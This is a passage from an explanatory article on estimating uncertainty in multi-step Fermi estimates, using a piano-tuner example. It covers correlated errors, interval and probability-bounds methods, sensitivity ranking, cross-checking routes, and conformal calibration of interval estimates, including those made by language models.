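The procedure above draws each factor separately, which treats their errors as independent. To give two factors a correlation of ρ, draw two independent numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂. Use *z*₁ for the first factor, and for the second use

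ρ*z*₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × *z*₂

This still has a variance of ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, and its correlation with *z*₁ is ρ. For more than two factors, OIML uses the same idea in matrix form. The estimator puts the variances and covariances in a matrix *U*, and software finds a triangular matrix *R* for which *R*<sup>T</sup>*R* = *U*, a step called Cholesky decomposition. Multiplying *R*<sup>T</sup> by a column of independent random numbers gives errors with the right correlations, which the estimator adds to the central values.

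The correlation usually has to come from judgement. One way to estimate it is to imagine learning that one factor lies at the top of its range, then consider how much the central estimate for another would change. Suppose a survey showed that 10% of households have a piano. An estimator who would then raise the central estimate for tunings per piano from 0.5 to about 0.7 is implying a correlation of 0.5, because 0.5 × 2<sup>0.5</sup> is 0.71. That correlation widens the range for the number of tuners from ×/÷ 2.9 to ×/÷ 3.6, or about 11 to 134. For a divisor such as tunings per tuner, a negative correlation compounds the errors.

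Another option is to include the common cause in the formula as a separate factor. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), a later part of the GUM about building formulas, describes ten 1,000-ohm resistors calibrated against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. If the laboratory connects the ten in series, the standard's error is added ten times, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give only 0.3 ohms. In the piano example, the common cause might be the estimator's optimism about pianos, drawn once per trial and applied to both factors.

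Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) point out in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that a single correlation gives rather little information about how two factors are related unless the form of the relationship is also known. For instance, two factors might be unrelated most of the time but go wrong together in extreme cases. The recipe above assumes the pattern that goes with bell curves, where joint extremes are less common.

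### Interval arithmetic and probability bounds

An estimator who can't justify any particular correlation between the factors can use interval arithmetic to calculate a range that holds for all of them. The method uses only the endpoints of the factor ranges, which for the tuners gives the 6 to 247 found earlier for fully aligned errors. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, explain that ordinary interval arithmetic doesn't restrict which values can occur together, which is different from assuming that the factors are probabilistically independent.

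Combining ranges without restricting which values can occur together can make the result needlessly wide. If 2.5% to 10% of households have a piano, then 90% to 97.5% don't. Adding the two ranges gives a total of 92.5% to 107.5%, although the two shares must add up to 100%.

If the factor ranges are absolute limits, the answer must lie within the combined range. If they are 90% intervals, each of the four has a 10% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 40%. The combined range is then only guaranteed to have 60% coverage. Its coverage is 90% if the errors are fully aligned and over 99% if they are independent.

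The estimator can guarantee at least 90% coverage, however the four factors depend on each other, by starting with a 97.5% interval for each. The chance that one or more of the intervals misses is then at most 4 × 2.5% = 10%.

| Assumption about the errors | 90% interval for the number of tuners |
|---|---|
| All independent | 13 to 109 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between piano share and tunings per piano | 11 to 134 |
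| All fully aligned | 6 to 247 |
| No assumption | 3 to 490 |

Some relationships between errors can be worse than full alignment. Suppose two factors each have a range of ×/÷ 2. If their errors are fully aligned, the highest 5% of products start at four times the central estimate. But if, within that highest 5%, the most extreme values of one factor occurred with the least extreme of the other, all of those products could be at least 5.2 times the central estimate. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling*, a 2011 paper, credits Williamson and Downs with explicit formulas for such limits.

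 According to that paper, they make the calculation very efficient.

Probability bounds also help when the estimator can't give a factor a precise distribution. Ferson and colleagues describe a probability box, a pair of curves that show the lowest and highest probability that the factor falls below each value. Suppose an estimator knows only that between 1% and 15% of households have a piano, with a median of 5%. The chance that the share is below 3% could then be anything from 0% to 50%.

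*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends this method to factors whose dependence is also unknown. The method cuts each factor's probability scale into slices and finds the lowest and highest result for every combination of slices. With two factors cut into halves, the probability that both fall in their upper halves is 25% if the factors are independent, and anywhere from 0% to 50% if their dependence is unknown. A program searches for the assignments of these probabilities that make the final probabilities as low and as high as possible. In Iskandar's example decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of outcomes.

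A range of 3 to 490 tuners is too wide for most purposes, and an estimator with good reason to think the errors are nearly independent would be ignoring that knowledge by using it. Comparing it with the range of 13 to 109 is still useful, because the difference shows how much the assumption of independence narrows the estimate.

### Ranking the factors

*Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how changes in a model's inputs influence its results. For a product of independent factors, the simplest version divides each factor's squared log width by the sum of all the squared log widths, as in the earlier table for the piano tuners. In that table, the two factors with ranges of ×/÷ 2 contributed the most, at 42% of the variance each.

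In a simulation, the estimator can fix one factor at its central value and run the trials again. Fixing the share of households with a piano narrows the final range from ×/÷ 2.9 to ×/÷ 2.2. When factors are correlated, the variance can't be divided cleanly between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two piano factors, 30% of the variance comes from their covariance, which belongs to both.

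The ranking shows which listed factor to research first, but it can't show whether the list is complete, because its percentages always add up to 100%. If the formula also needs the unlisted factor of ×/÷ 3 from the earlier example, that factor accounts for 52% of the true variance, and the top two factors in the ranking account for only about 21% each.

### Adding a factor for what the formula leaves out

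Measurement scientists often know that something affects a result but not in which direction. OIML's guide to building formulas recommends including such an effect as an extra factor with a central value of 1, like the unlisted factor in the earlier piano example.

The guide's example is a test of how much cadmium, a toxic metal, leaks out of ceramic dishes into acid. The basic formula uses the concentration of cadmium, the volume of liquid and the surface area of the dish. The full formula adds factors for the strength of the acid, the duration of the test and the temperature, each with a central value of 1. The result has a standard uncertainty of 9.7%, compared with 7.7% if the temperature factor is left out. The temperature factor therefore provides 38% of the variance, even though it doesn't change the central estimate.

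The laboratory could measure the effect of temperature by experiment, whereas someone making a Fermi estimate has to guess how large the omissions might be. OIML suggests looking for omissions with a checklist or a cause-and-effect diagram. This should help, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will still miss some and underestimate how much they matter.

An omission belongs in the formula if the estimator can name it and knows its direction. OIML advises against leaving out a known correction and widening the range to make up for it. Someone who knows that schools have pianos should add those pianos and save the extra factor for effects they can't estimate.

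### A second route to the number of piano tuners

A second decomposition can reveal a mistake in the first if it uses different inputs. The first route starts from the demand for tuning. Another could start from a business directory, with these invented figures:

| Factor | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Piano-tuning businesses listed in the city | 30 | ×/÷ 1.2 |
| Tuners per listed business | 1.5 | ×/÷ 1.4 |
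| Share of the city's tuners who work for a listed business | 60% | ×/÷ 1.5 |

This gives 30 × 1.5 / 0.6 = 75 tuners. If the errors are independent, the range runs from 75 / 1.75 to 75 × 1.75, or 43 to 131. The two routes share no factors, so a wrong guess about how often people tune their pianos can't affect both.

According to OIML, estimates from alternative formulas should agree within their stated uncertainties. To check this, we add the squared log widths of the two ranges, which gives 0.214 + 0.059 = 0.273. The square root is 0.522, and 10<sup>0.522</sup> is 3.3. If both routes are sound and their errors are unrelated, the larger estimate should be less than 3.3 times the smaller one in nine cases out of ten. Here it is twice as large, so the routes agree reasonably well.

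The gap may still have a cause worth finding. The first formula gives the number of full-time tuners the city has work for, but a directory also lists part-timers. The estimator has to decide which of these the question is about.

There are several ways to combine the results:

| Method | 90% interval for the number of tuners |
|---|---|
| Demand route alone | 13 to 109 |
| Directory route alone | 43 to 131 |
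| Equal mixture of the two | 16 to 124 |
| Combined as independent measurements | 39 to 106 |

The estimator makes the mixture by pooling the same number of simulated results from each formula, then reads off the 5th and 95th percentiles. This suits someone who thinks either formula could be right. Unequal numbers would give one formula more weight.

The last row averages the two estimates on the logarithmic scale, with more weight on the more precise one. Its range is the narrowest on that scale because the average assumes that both formulas are right and that their errors partly cancel. If either formula rests on a wrong structural assumption, the narrow range isn't justified.

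In an example from OIML's guide, the estimates aren't independent because they come from four statistical models applied to the same measurements of copper in flour. The results are between 3.21 and 3.39 micrograms per gram, with standard uncertainties from 0.14 to 0.19. Their weighted average has an uncertainty of 0.17. It would have been about 0.08 if the four results had come from independent measurements, which provide more information than four models applied to the same data.

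If the directory route had given 300 tuners instead of 75, the estimates would have differed by a factor of eight, far more than the limit of 3.3. The mixture would run from 16 to about 460, with one group of results around 40 and another around 300. OIML recommends investigating such disagreements. If the estimator can't find the cause, the mixture is a reasonable range to report, but it includes only the formulas someone thought of.

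### Comparing direct and decomposed intervals

The estimator can also check the result against a direct estimate written down before making the formula. The direct range for the tuners was 10 to 200, or 45 ×/÷ 4.5, and the decomposed one is 37.5 ×/÷ 2.9. The central estimates are close, but this is weak confirmation because the same person made both and may have had the same misconceptions.

The difference in width is more informative. The decomposed range would be as wide as the direct one if the formula had an extra independent factor, uncertain by ×/÷ 2.9. An estimator who reports the narrower range is therefore claiming that omissions and correlations add much less uncertainty than that. If there is evidence for this claim, such as a census or a survey of piano owners, the narrower range makes sense. Otherwise the wider one is safer.

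If the decomposed range is wider than the direct one, the direct estimate may have been overconfident. But the estimator may also know something about the total that isn't in the formula, such as the number of piano tuners in a similar city, and could use it to make a second estimate by a different route.

### Widening an intuitive range

All of these methods start from the estimator's own ranges, which are usually too narrow. Advice to widen a range is hard to follow, because people who know they are overconfident may have widened it already. In 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed starting with a range that feels reasonable, without aiming for any particular probability, and then widening it by a fixed amount.

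The amount of widening comes from Alpert and Raiffa's result that 50% ranges contained only a third of the values. On a bell curve, a range that contains a third of the values extends 0.43 standard deviations on each side of the center, and one that contains half extends 0.67, so the range should be about 1.5 times as wide. For a 95% range, Gelman then multiplies this width by three. If the quantity has to be positive, he does this on a logarithmic scale.

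He tried it on the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady. His intuitive range was 20,000 to 100,000, which became a 50% range of about 13,000 to 150,000. Both ranges contain the true number, 89,214. Before settling on the intuitive range, he had multiplied 300 yards a game by 16 games a season and 20 seasons to get 96,000. He thought this was too high, but it was only 8% above the true number.

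The method works less well at high nominal levels. Gelman's rule would turn the same intuitive range into a 95% range of about 1,200 to 1.7 million yards. The upper end would require more than 5,000 yards a game, which is impossible. A fixed multiplier is based on how overconfident people are on average and doesn't account for what this estimator knows about football. One example also isn't enough to tell whether the method gives the right coverage.

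### Conformal adjustment

An estimator with a record of past intervals and true values can calculate the correction from their own mistakes. Conformal adjustment does this without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. In the version that Epstein and colleagues used, each past case gets a score, which is the distance by which the true value *y* lay outside the interval from *L* to *U*:

score = the larger of *L* − *y* and *y* − *U*

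If the true value was inside, the score is negative. The estimator sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

*k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up

where 1 − α is the nominal level. The new interval extends beyond the original by that score at both ends.

With 19 past estimates and a 90% target, *k* is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the correction is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.3 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, meaning the true value lay outside the range by a factor of two. The estimator then halves the lower end of the next range and doubles the upper end. If the past ranges came from mixing two routes, the tuner range of 16 to 124 would become about 8 to 250.

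The method works because the score of a new case that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any rank among their scores. With 19 old cases, the new score has 20 possible ranks. It falls in the lowest 18 of them 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the widened interval contains the true value.

This is also why short records aren't enough. With eight past cases, *k* would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to nine, but there are only eight scores. A 90% target needs at least nine cases, and a 99% target at least 99. At those minimums, the worst miss sets the correction.

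The 90% coverage is also an average over all the records an estimator might have had. With 19 cases, coverage varies from record to record with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and about one record in twelve would give coverage below 80%.

### Results with language models

Epstein and colleagues calculated the corrections from 500 Fermi questions and tested them on another 500. The adjusted intervals came close to their nominal levels for all three main models. The average interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone.

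*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports similar success with population statistics. Coverage of the 95% intervals was at most 44% before adjustment and close to 95% afterward for most groups of answers. Because the questions ranged from percentages to salaries, the researchers scaled the correction to the width of each interval. They divided each past error by the width of its interval and used a high percentile of these ratios as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, an estimate of 18% with a range of 14% to 22% would become 6% to 30%. Answers with wider original intervals still have wider intervals after the correction, which preserves the model's indication of which answers are less certain.

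The researchers calculated a separate correction for each combination of model, effort level and dataset, using only 30% of the answers to at most 100 questions. With 30 cases and a 95% target, *k* is 30, so the worst miss determines the width of every interval in the group. The researchers flagged groups with fewer than 15 cases as too small, but the formula needs at least 19 for a 95% target. The adjusted intervals may therefore be too wide to be useful, even if their coverage is good.

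### When the track record doesn't apply

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. Both studies met this condition fairly well because they drew their calibration and test questions from the same collections. Their results therefore show that the correction works for more questions of the same kind, but not that it works for new kinds.

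Suppose a correction gives 90% coverage on old questions with bell-shaped errors. If the errors on new questions are typically twice as large and the original ranges are no wider, coverage falls to 59%. This could happen if someone builds a record on quantities that are easy to look up and then estimates the cost of an unusual project. A record from one language model also may not apply to its successor or to the same model with a different prompt.

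Even with similar questions, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. An estimator could have 99% coverage on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, and still reach 90% overall. The correction also doesn't identify the cause of the errors. If an estimator's misses are nearly all underestimates, extending both ends equally adds unnecessary width at the lower end, and correcting the central estimate first would work better.

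### A procedure for multi-step estimates

These steps combine the methods above with the findings on how people estimate. Experiments support some of the steps individually, but not the sequence as a whole.

1. Write down a direct 90% interval before choosing a formula. This rests on theory, since it provides a range to compare with the result.
2. Split the quantity only if you know the parts better than the whole. Experiments support this for the accuracy of central estimates, but their results on intervals conflict.
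3. Ask for the low and high ends of each factor as separate questions. Experiments on single quantities mostly support this, but they didn't multiply the answers.
4. Write down why the result could be far too high or far too low. Experiments support this for questions with two possible answers. Then add the omissions you can estimate to the formula, and include an extra factor centred on 1 for the rest, which rests on theory.
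5. Simulate the result with plausible correlations, and compare it with the range for fully aligned errors. This rests on mathematics, and the correlations are usually guesses.
6. Build a second route with different inputs. Mix the results if they agree, and look for the cause if they don't. This rests on theory and on practice in measurement science.
7. If you have enough similar past cases, all estimated in the same way, apply a conformal adjustment. Two studies of language models support this step, and for similar questions there is also a mathematical guarantee.
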